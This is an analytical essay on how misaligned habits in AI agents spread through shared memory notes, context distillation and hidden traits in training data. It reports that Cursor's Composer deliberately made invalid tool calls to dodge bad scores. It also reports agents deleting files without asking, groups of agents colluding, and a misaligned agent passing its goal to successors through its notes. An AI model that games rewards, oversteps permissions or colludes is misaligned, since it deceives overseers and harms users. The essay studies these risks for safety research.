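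The researchers had trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool appropriately. After five rounds of easy problems, tool use on the hard ones fell from 59% to 29% in one version and from 57% to 17% in the other. Accuracy fell from 62% to 49% and from 59% to 45%, slightly below the 50% of the version without this training. The agents had learned to neglect the tool on easy problems, where that worked, and carried the habit over to hard ones, where it didn't. This isn't a moral failing, but the coding company's agents overextended a habit in the same way when they learned from test files that users dislike questions.

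### Preferences and beliefs

Notes unrelated to a task can affect how an agent does it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes about a user's private life and then asked them to do professional tasks. In one scenario, the notes included the user's habit of skimming novels, and the agent had to merge a large product catalogue using either a quick or a comprehensive check. The researchers counted how often private preferences like this one pushed important settings towards worse values.

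Across eight models, the average share of important settings that got worse ranged from 38 to 83%, compared with 5 to 12% when the notes were equally personal but neutral. These cases are extreme because an automated process had revised the scenarios to maximize the effect. But even a small proportion of biased notes could produce nearly the full effect. Common memory systems also tended to drop the personal context when they stored a preference, which turned a remark about holidays or hobbies into a general instruction.

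The researchers examined the internal activity of one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that the biased notes shifted it in the same direction as explicit instructions to act on those biases. This suggests that the model treats a note about a thrifty user somewhat like an order to save money. If this is generally true, a shared folder of notes works like a second set of instructions that nobody has reviewed.

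*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether reading and conversation have a similar effect on opinions. The researchers asked a model a question, had it read or converse, and asked again with that material still in its context. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When another model used factual arguments to persuade it, GPT-5 changed 72.7%.

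A model's stated views can change without anyone arguing with it. Grok 4 changed its answer on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts, and models generally moved towards the side that the text supported. Doing online research changed fewer stated answers, only 1.7% in GPT-5's case. Some answers would probably change if the researchers asked twice, so the smallest shifts may mean little. Removing the sentences most relevant to a question did not reliably reduce the effect of reading, which suggests that a text's general outlook matters as well as its arguments. The researchers only put the texts into the context and did not change the weights, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, begins by describing the texts as training data.

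A model's actions can change at a different rate from its stated beliefs. During persuasion, stated beliefs shifted early, while the models' choices of action kept changing over more rounds. After online research, GPT-5 changed 9.9% of its actions but barely changed its stated answers. A developer who checks for drift by asking an agent about its views could therefore miss some of what a successor would learn from its transcripts.

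### How drift spreads between agents

Han and colleagues also tested how agents influence one another by having groups of eight decide whether to collude. Every agent could see the others' actions in earlier rounds and the results. Collusion succeeded only if enough agents took part. In one version, success multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2 and failure multiplied it by 0.8, while an agent that stayed out kept what it had.

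If an agent expects collusion to succeed with probability p, colluding multiplies its capital on average by

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.4p.

This is greater than 1 when p is above one half, so an agent that cares only about capital should join in once it thinks success is more likely than failure. Watching others succeed is the sort of evidence that would convince it.

The researchers had trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid collusion. When collusion needed four participants to succeed, the untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time at the start, and the best-trained version 35.7%. Over three rounds, collusion increased when two or four participants were enough. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often almost to zero. In one group that needed four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the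 third.

Han and colleagues describe this as a tipping point. Their results support that description of the agents' behaviour, but I am less sure that the agents' values changed. The cautious agents' quoted reasoning is about which choice is safest, and those agents joined in once the odds looked better. They may have wanted the same thing all along. The experiment also shows that shared experience can strengthen good behaviour, since failed collusion discouraged further attempts. For a collective with a common memory, a lot would depend on whether the first few violations succeeded.

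Redwood Research argues that the values most likely to spread through a shared memory might be those that lead an agent to seek long-term influence, even if such values are rare at first. Most other goals give an agent no reason to care what later agents want. For example, an agent that wants a program to pass its tests can simply finish the job. But an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to make later agents share its aims, and it can use the memory to do so. Many of these values would be dangerous, and tests before release could miss the problem because it might appear only after a long chain of notes that testers cannot reproduce.

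This argument is plausible but covers only half of the process. Wanting to influence later agents makes an agent more likely to write a note, but it doesn't make the next agent more likely to accept it. A value would spread only if each agent that held it persuaded more than one other, on average, before someone removed the notes. The lessons in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues could spread more easily because the memory system stored them for their usefulness, so no agent had to want them to spread.

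Redwood calls the risk speculative, partly because it is unclear what kind of memory the values would spread through. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay et al., 2026) has since found that notes left by a deliberately misaligned agent can pass its goal to later agents, including ones running on newer models.

### Whether removing the memory removes the drift

Zhao and colleagues tested removal most directly, by taking out the stored lessons and measuring the behaviour again. Three other studies compared behaviour with and without memory: the office tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the handwritten cases by Shao and colleagues, and the experiments by Dabas and colleagues. When the weights are frozen, this comparison is as informative as deleting the notes afterwards.

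Other work does not test the assumption that the AI returns to normal. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the conversation or reading, and left open how long the shifts last and whether later interactions would reverse them. Han and colleagues describe the drift as persistent, but their simulations never remove the agents' accumulated history. Redwood does not test its claim that a developer can almost always reset the AI. The assumption is safe if the reset restores the whole context.

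Asking an agent to be more careful with its notes helps less. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories only as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the 99.4% measured with the same weights and no memory.

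## How context is trained into weights

An agent that relies on notes has to reread them in every session. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2026) points out that long contexts slow a model down, take up memory and tend to make its answers worse. Developers therefore have an ordinary reason to train the effect of the notes into the weights, which context distillation is designed to do. The method copies whatever effect a context has on behaviour, whether the context is a medical handbook or a folder of notes that has made agents hasty.

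Later work usually credits the idea to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022). Newer methods differ mainly in who writes the training text and how they handle many contexts.

### Teacher and student

Context distillation uses two models, a teacher and a student, which often start from the same weights. The teacher gets a prompt x and a context c, while the student gets only x. For example, x could be a request to tidy up some code, and c could be the notes that the company's agents have written. At each position in a response y, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the student's weights θ to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

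The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible tokens v,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)).

It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

Let T_t be the teacher's distribution over the token at position t, given c, x and the earlier tokens of y. Let S_t be the student's distribution, given x and the same earlier tokens, and let |y| be the number of tokens in y. In the older, off-policy form of the method, the teacher writes y. Averaged over the length of the response, the quantity that training reduces is

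L_off(θ) = E_{x, y from the teacher} [ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL(T_t ‖ S_t) ],

where E stands for the average over prompts and responses. In the on-policy form, which *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* introduced for this purpose, the student writes y without seeing c, and the two distributions swap places:

L_on(θ) = E_{x, y from the student} [ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL(S_t ‖ T_t) ].

Off-policy training only trains the student to continue the teacher's text. If the teacher usually deletes files without asking, the student learns little about what to do after asking. In use, the student continues its own text, so it may end up in situations its training hardly covered. On-policy training avoids this mismatch because the teacher corrects the student at each token of the student's own response.

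The direction of the divergence matters when the student can't copy the teacher exactly. KL(T ‖ S) is large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often does, so minimizing it makes the student spread its probability over all the teacher's options. Minimizing KL(S ‖ T) instead makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely options and perhaps drop the rest, because that divergence is large if the student often does something the teacher almost never does. A habit that the notes bring out only occasionally is therefore probably more likely to survive off-policy training.

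### One update with two options

Suppose a model deletes a file without asking 10% of the time when it has no memory, and 40% of the time when it has one. Otherwise it asks first. The teacher's probabilities for deleting and asking are then 0.4 and 0.6, and the student's are 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the two losses are

KL(T ‖ S) = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.311

KL(S ‖ T) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.226.

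Here a single number, z, stands in for the billions of weights in a real model. It is the logarithm of the odds of deleting, so the probability of deleting is q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability starts at 0.1, so z starts at ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.197. Each update multiplies the slope of the loss by a step size, here 1, and subtracts the result from z.

The slope of the off-policy loss is q − 0.4 = −0.3. The update raises z to −1.897 and q, the student's probability of deleting without asking, to 13.0%. The slope of the on-policy loss is q(1 − q) times the student's log odds minus the teacher's, or 0.09 × (−1.792) ≈ −0.161. This update raises z to −2.036 and q to 11.5%. After ten updates, q is about 36% with the off-policy loss and 32% with the on-policy loss.

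Both versions stop at 40%, where the loss is zero, because nothing in the loss rewards deleting for its own sake. A perfect student therefore deletes without asking 40% of the time even with no notes, as often as the teacher did with them, so wiping the notes no longer brings the rate back to the original 10%.

On-policy training can make a student model more likely to delete without asking, even when most of the responses it trains on show it asking. The student starts out asking in nine out of ten of its own responses, but the teacher gives asking a probability of only 0.6, so training on those responses makes the student less likely to ask. Someone who read only the responses could miss this, because the change comes from the teacher's probabilities.

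The result also depends on how often the teacher has the notes. If the notes are in the teacher's context for half of the training examples, the off-policy student settles at 25%, the average of 10% and 40%. The on-policy student averages the log odds instead and settles at about 21%. A successor trained on agents with different memories would similarly end up with a compromise between them.

Even a loss of zero determines the student's behaviour only on prompts like those in training. If all of those prompts involve old test files, the loss does not show whether the student will ask before it changes a supplier's bank details. That depends on how the habit of asking generalises.

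### Training on past experience

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* used the method to train a model on lessons from its own work, which is close to training a successor on its predecessor's notes. A model first solved mathematics problems or played simple text games. It then reread each attempt and wrote general lessons from it, without being told whether its mathematics solutions were correct. The researchers combined the lessons into a list of up to 16,384 tokens for mathematics and 8,192 for games, put the list into a frozen teacher's context, and trained a student for 50 steps.

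They also distilled system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) for answering medical questions and recognising harmful content. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or games won when the same model was both teacher and student.

| Task and model | No context | Context in prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
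| Frozen Lake game, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Sokoban game, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Harmful-content prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The students did better without the context than the original model did with it. The context cannot explain all of this improvement, since the students also practised on training problems that the original model had not seen, but the context's effect clearly carried over. In the first two rows, the researchers picked the lists of lessons at random, without checking their quality. For Sokoban, they used the list that had scored best in a trial.

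Condensed lessons worked better than raw records. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.1% to 70.5% when the researchers put earlier problems and solutions into the context unchanged, but rose to 77.4% when they used extracted lessons instead. Liang and colleagues likewise found that notes encouraged skipping confirmation more strongly than transcripts did. A teacher may therefore pass on more, whether the lessons are good or bad, when it reads a condensed memory file instead of the original transcripts.

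Smaller models often did worse with the larger model's lessons in their own context, but improved when they learned from the larger model while it had the lessons in its context. A successor may therefore pick up a habit through training even if it would have understood little of the notes.

With a frozen teacher, the Sokoban score was 53.9%. When teacher and student shared the same weights and changed together, the score was 18.8% and training sometimes broke down. This instability arose within a single training run, so a chain in which each finished student becomes the next teacher could behave differently.

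### Adapters for single documents

Ordinary context distillation needs a new training run for every context. Doc-to-LoRA avoids this by generating the weight change directly. A LoRA adapter is a small addition to a model's weights, which otherwise stay frozen. It replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + αBA,

where B and A are much smaller tables and α is a scale factor. Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network, with 309 million weights of its own, to read a document and produce such an adapter in one pass. The training used the off-policy loss over a large collection of documents, but changed only the second network. Generating an adapter for a new document then took less than a second.

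In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text and asked the model for it without showing it the text. The second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but the model answered almost perfectly for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times as much as it could normally read. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got when it could read the passage. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer generator that beat earlier ones but still did worse than a model that reads the text.

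If this also worked for agents' notes, a developer could turn a memory file into a weight change every evening. The change would be stored in an adapter, separate from the original weights, so removing the adapter would undo it. But removing the adapter would not undo any changes passed on to a successor trained on the adapted model's output.

### One adapter for everything, or one for each context

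A developer with many contexts can train them one after another into the same adapter or give each its own. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, compared the two. In the cumulative version, the model with weights θ_i learns to answer a question q without context c_i as its predecessor answered with it:

θ_i = argmin_θ KL(p_{θ_{i−1}}(· | q, c_i) ‖ p_θ(· | q)),

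where p_θ is the output distribution of a model with weights θ, and argmin means the weights that make the divergence as small as possible. If every step worked perfectly, the final model would behave like the original model with all the contexts in front of it at once. A successor at the end of such a chain would carry the effect of every memory its predecessors had ever used.

In practice, the cumulative version failed badly. Zheng and colleagues scored SQuAD answers from 0 to 100 by how well their words overlapped with the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.0 without the passage and 85.4 with it. With a separate adapter for the right passage, it scored 57.0, or about 47 if the system had to find the adapter itself. The three cumulative methods scored between 0 and 1.6. Because this is far below the 22.0 the model scored without the passage, training must have damaged its ability to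 answer as well as erasing what it had learned.

Training on just one more document caused most of the drop in performance. On questions about stories, a smaller model scored 26.5 with the adapter just after training on the relevant document, and 6.6 after training on the next one. New facts can evidently overwrite old ones quickly. It would be risky to assume the same will happen to value drift, since each new document in this test covered something different. If every memory file contains some version of "don't ask first", each round of training reinforces the habit.

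Separate adapters had side effects too. When Qwen2.5-7B answered general-knowledge questions with an adapter always switched on, its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 72.4%, even though the adapter's document was irrelevant to the questions. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a check that switches the adapter off if the model's confidence in its first token seems low.

### What gets lost

Transferring a document into an adapter lowered the word-overlap score on SQuAD by about an eighth to a third, depending on the method and the model, while the students in the first table lost nothing from their lessons and system prompts. These experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the pattern is plausible. A general instruction affects many answers in the same direction, so a student has many chances to learn it, while a fact from a document may matter for only one question.

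This would be a problem for the company's agents, because a successor might forget the supplier's name and the reason for an exception but keep the tendency to act without asking. Training could easily lose a qualification such as "only for test files", especially if few training prompts involve anything other than test files.

### Transcripts and users' replies

The simplest alternative is fine-tuning, which makes every token in a set of transcripts more likely. Suppose the agents from the two-option example produce 1,000 transcripts, and in 400 of them they delete a file without asking. If the developer removes the notes from the transcripts and trains a model on the remaining text, the best-fitting model deletes without asking 40% of the time. Off-policy context distillation gives the same result, but it uses the probabilities of all the actions the agent could have taken, while fine-tuning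 uses only the action it took.

Fine-tuning also copies the weaknesses of whichever model produced the transcripts. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on replies that two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, had given to real users. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers, and from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations, and fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the bad replies too.

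Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore developed a method that uses the user's next message as the context. If a user wants only a yes or no and gets a whole sentence, the next message might be a complaint. The same model, given this complaint in advance, would be less likely to write the extra words. For each token y_t of the original reply, training uses the signal

A_t = log [ p_θ(y_t | x, o, y_<t) / p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

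where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y_<t is the reply up to that token. Training makes the token more likely if A_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. On average, for text that the model itself has written, this has the same effect as on-policy context distillation.

Training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 such exchanges from 14,000 conversations raised its AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its IFEval score from 83.9 to 85.0. The model also improved slightly at mathematics, coding and general knowledge. These conversations came from a collection selected for useful feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and the mathematics and coding score fell slightly. When a user simply changed the subject, the signal was close to zero.

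The method also adapted quickly to individual users. Judges preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. When that user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preference.

At the coding company, harmful lessons could therefore reach the weights without any memory file. If the model asks for confirmation and an impatient user replies "just go ahead", a model that had seen that reply in advance would have been less likely to ask. Training would then make the model less likely to ask the next user. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may encourage behaviour that conflicts with safety rules, and that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts at manipulation. They suggest that a developer could add principles to the teacher's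 context to guide how the teacher interprets feedback.

### When the notes come back

A successor may well encounter notes that have already been trained into its weights, if they are still in the shared folder. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that giving a model back the context it was trained on often makes it perform worse. They tested 14 combinations of task and model after on-policy context distillation. In eight of them, restoring the context both lowered accuracy and made the model get many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it.

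Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without its old system prompt and 65.3% with it. On Sokoban, Qwen3-4B won 51.8% of games without its hints and 40.6% with them. Some trained models still benefited from the context. One small model won 73.4% of its Frozen Lake games without hints and 86.5% with them, probably because it had not fully absorbed the hints.

Wang and colleagues also report how often the context turned a success into a failure. This rate reached 41.2% in one version of Frozen Lake, but it partly reflects chance, because the model played each game only once in each condition and chose its moves with some randomness. The drops in overall accuracy are better evidence, though all the experiments used only one training run per setting.

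This happens because the loss compares the teacher with the student only when the student lacks the context, so it doesn't constrain what the student does when the context is present. Wang and colleagues added a second term that keeps the student's answers with the context close to its answers without it. This reduced the rate of spoiled answers in 12 of the 14 settings, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. But in the Frozen Lake case where the hints still helped, it made the student worse at using them.

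These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether putting the notes back in context would strengthen or weaken a habit already trained into the weights. In the two-option example, the notes raised the odds of deleting without asking sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. If they had the same effect on a student that had already learned the habit, the odds would rise to 4:1, and the student would delete without asking 80% of the time. If the notes had become redundant, the figure would stay at 40%. A developer would have to test the successor with and without the old notes to find out.

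### How deployed models learn from use

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of how it trains its coding model, Composer. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, the main training uses simulated coding sessions that closely resemble real ones. Jackson and colleagues describe another method, which applies rewards to real users' sessions. In a test with Composer 1.5, this method increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

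Live training produced another unwanted habit besides the needless questions. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the requests as failures. The reward had shaped the model's behaviour without leaving any notes to inspect.

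Composer 2's training also affects the summaries it writes of its own work during long tasks, which it then continues from. The final reward applies to both the summaries and the actions, so training reinforces whatever kind of summary leads to a high score. If the reward measured only whether the task got finished, summaries that omitted a restriction could score better than summaries that kept it. Cursor's reward also covers code quality and communication, which might limit this but does not necessarily protect every restriction.

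Cursor trained the next version using context distillation itself. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company finds a point where the model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. It inserts a short hint into the context, such as a list of available tools, and uses the model with the hint as the teacher. An on-policy KL loss then moves the model without the hint towards the teacher's probabilities for that turn. Cursor applied this method to coding style and communication as well as to tool mistakes.

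This shows that context distillation is practical in a commercial product, but Cursor writes the hints for training and does not say it takes them from agents' accumulated memories. Cursor's accounts of its training may also be out of date. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the description of live training to March 2026, and TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) covered the newer method in May. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, has since added Grok to its listed models.

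Cursor seems to have used both of the starting points that matter for a ratchet, the current weights and the original ones. Its live updates continue training the version already in use. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are both built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which suggests that Cursor went back to the same original weights for the newer version. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the data include transcripts from earlier versions, which could bring back those versions' habits.

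## Traits that pass through training data unnoticed

Several experiments since 2025 have shown that a model can pick up a habit from training data that contains no examples of it. This makes it harder to fix context distillation, which can copy a bad habit along with useful lessons. The coding company could throw out every transcript in which an agent skipped a check, strip the shared notes from the rest and train the successor on what remained, but the successor might still learn to skip checks. A collective that filtered its data this way, to pass on its skills without its accumulated deviations, would face the same risk.

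### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preference from data unrelated to that preference. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. In the main experiment, a teacher model prompted to love owls wrote number sequences, and a student model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too.

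Later researchers have followed nearly the same steps. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell a model that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded answers that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the cat prompt, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

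Some numbers could still be linked to cats, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives or the computer codes for the letters c, a and t. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) therefore had another model flag sequences with such links. Student models still learned the preference from the sequences that passed.

Training on any numbers might shift a model's favourite animal, so the experiments need a control. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on numbers from a teacher without a special preference. The probability of naming the target animal rose by only 0.03 percentage points on average. When the teacher preferred that animal, the average rise was 3.0 points, and 9.1 in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures average over the whole course of training and include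 animals for which the preference hardly transferred, so the rise in a single case can be far larger. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems also transmitted preferences, even after the researchers removed all those with wrong answers. The average rise was 3.3 points, and 13.3 in Gemma-3-4B.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in lists of colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals, in answers to common-sense questions, and in news summaries. Its strength varied a lot. Lists of names strongly passed on all nine animal preferences, while news summaries almost always passed on a love of whales but never a love of giraffes.

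Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that this is context distillation on prompts unrelated to the context. The number experiments show that a student's answers can change even on questions that look nothing like its training prompts.

Researchers mostly study a model's favourite animal because it is easy to measure. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour through mathematical reasoning, and *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports on models that picked up violent tendencies from data with no references to violence. None of these experiments used notes that agents wrote at work. If such notes have a similar effect, the company's successor could become hastier by training on transcripts in which haste could not show, such as one of an agent writing a function that sorts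 a list.

### Why the starting model matters

Subliminal learning is most reliable when the teacher and the student start as the same model. Egan and colleagues summarise a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. If a student shares the teacher's starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

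A toy model shows how this works. Suppose a model's answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the question. Both weights start at 0, and the teacher's have since moved to 1 and 0.5. On a question about numbers, with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 1, the teacher answers 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while a student with the starting weights answers 0. One training step on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.5, changes the student's weights by

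0.5 × 0.7 × (0.2, 1) = (0.07, 0.35).

A question about animals has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The student answers 0.07, a small move towards the teacher's answer of 1, although it has never trained on a question about animals. A model with a different history might represent the same question about numbers as x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = 1. Training it on the same answer changes w₁ to −0.07, which moves its answer about animals away from the teacher's.

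The theorem concerns the weights taken together, so an individual trait can still move away from the teacher's, and it doesn't establish how far the student will move over thousands of steps. But successors in one lineage often meet its main condition, a shared starting point. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, for example, share a base model. Reinitialisation guarantees that the condition is met, and under continued training a successor starts with the teacher's weights but without its notes, which is how most of these experiments begin.

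Switching to an unrelated base model would probably block much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. Hu and colleagues cite research in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of topics, as transcripts of real work usually do.

### A direction inside the model

For about a year, it was unclear how a list of numbers could carry anything about cats. In June 2026, Blank and colleagues proposed that the teacher's prompt affects its activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) much as a steering vector would. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to the activations, whatever the question is.

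To measure the push, they ran the original model on the same number prompts x with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. They then measured how training had changed the student:

v_teacher = average over x of [h_original(cat prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average over x of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)],

where h stands for the activations. The student's vector increasingly lined up with the teacher's as training went on. With a student trained on neutral numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

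Alignment alone doesn't prove that the vector causes the transfer, so the researchers also manipulated the vector directly. When they removed it from the teacher's activations but left the cat prompt in place, students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they added it to a model that had no cat prompt, students trained on that model's numbers acquired the preference. In a student that had already acquired the preference, resetting the activations along the student's own vector removed more than half of the effect. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the rest needs another explanation.

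On this account, adding the cat vector makes a model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, in ways peculiar to that model. A filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the odd number choices. The student can reproduce those choices by learning the vector, so it can also acquire the love of cats from the filtered data.

It also predicts fairly well which traits will pass. Among 16 animals, the ones whose vectors could change the original model's favourite were mostly the ones students learned to prefer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences. Different models represent the same animal differently, which would explain why traits seldom pass between them. When the model OLMo was given its own animal vectors, it got worse at predicting number sequences written by an animal-loving Qwen model.

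Two other results suggest that the link between numbers and animals lies in arbitrary details of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained models on uniformly random numbers, leaving out those they calculated would push the model away from a chosen animal. This changed which animal the models named as their favourite. The most effective numbers varied between models and even between training runs, so a developer could not screen data against a fixed list of bad numbers.

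If notes work like the cat prompt, a blunt tendency should pass to successors more easily than a careful rule. "Don't ask first" could plausibly shift a model's internal activity in the same direction on every task, whereas "Don't ask first for test files, but always ask about payments" has to shift it in different directions on different tasks. Blank and colleagues found that students did not pick up prompts that a single vector describes poorly. Dabas and colleagues found that biased notes shift a model's internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions, which makes this prediction more plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a student.

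### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of one training method. Most of the experiments train a LoRA adapter, the small addition to frozen weights that Charakorn and colleagues also used. The adapter's rank, the width of its two small tables, limits how complex the change can be. A love of cats passed best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, and both grew weaker at higher and lower ranks. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights.

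The effect also depends on the prompt. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf after training, with a rank-32 adapter, on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves. Before training, it named the wolf 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
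| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The large effects appear only where the training and test prompts match. The figures of just under 20% in the last column probably reflect the ChatGPT prompt itself, since they are nearly the same after two different kinds of training. In further tests with cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only while the model was processing the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, which recovered most of the preference.

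These are good reasons not to expect a successor to inherit every quirk of an agent. They are weaker in practice than they appear in the table, because developers often train and run agents under similar conditions, as Cursor does with Composer. It is also unclear how common the effect is outside small open models. Cloud and colleagues consistently found it in larger models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

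Training data can also carry a trait that the student fails to learn. Hu and colleagues built SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that best explains a set of training data. It first finds a string of freely chosen numbers that helps the frozen model predict the data well when used in place of a system prompt. It then asks the model to put that string into words and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. The resulting prompt named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best rival method did so in seven, and the others in none.

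SALVE also recovered the trait from data that had left the student's preferences unchanged. When Hu and colleagues altered the training slightly, for example by adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, models that had seemed immune began to learn the trait. Old transcripts that had no visible effect on one successor could therefore affect the next one just because the company changed its training method.

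### Blocking a hidden trait

By autumn 2026, researchers had methods that blocked most of the transfer in small experiments. Yanagisawa and colleagues' method, liminal training, penalises the student for moving away from the original model early on:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × KL(original ‖ student).

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. On number sequences, the penalty cut the average rise in the target animal's probability from 3.0 points to 0.2. On mathematics solutions, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.85, while accuracy improved by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Results varied between models. Llama-3-8B's accuracy improved by 7.3 points less with the penalty, and Gemma-3-4B's preference for the animal still rose by 4.1 points. Applying the penalty late in training, paraphrasing the prompts, and freezing some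 of the model's layers all worked less well.

Liminal training needs an original model to compare against. If each successor were compared against its immediate predecessor, the penalty would keep it close to that predecessor, including any drift the predecessor had already accumulated.

Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, a method for finding a trait that the developer hasn't identified in advance. The developer has one teacher produce several datasets on different subjects and trains a separate copy of the same model on each. The trait should change the weights by a similar amount every time, while the effect of useful skills should vary from subject to subject. To find the consistent part, STIFLE divides (roughly) the average change in each direction by its variance across subjects. For example, a skill might change the weights by 5 units on average with a variance of 4, while a trait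 changes them by 1 unit with a variance of 0.01. The skill accounts for most of the average change, but after the division it scores 1.25 and the trait scores 100.

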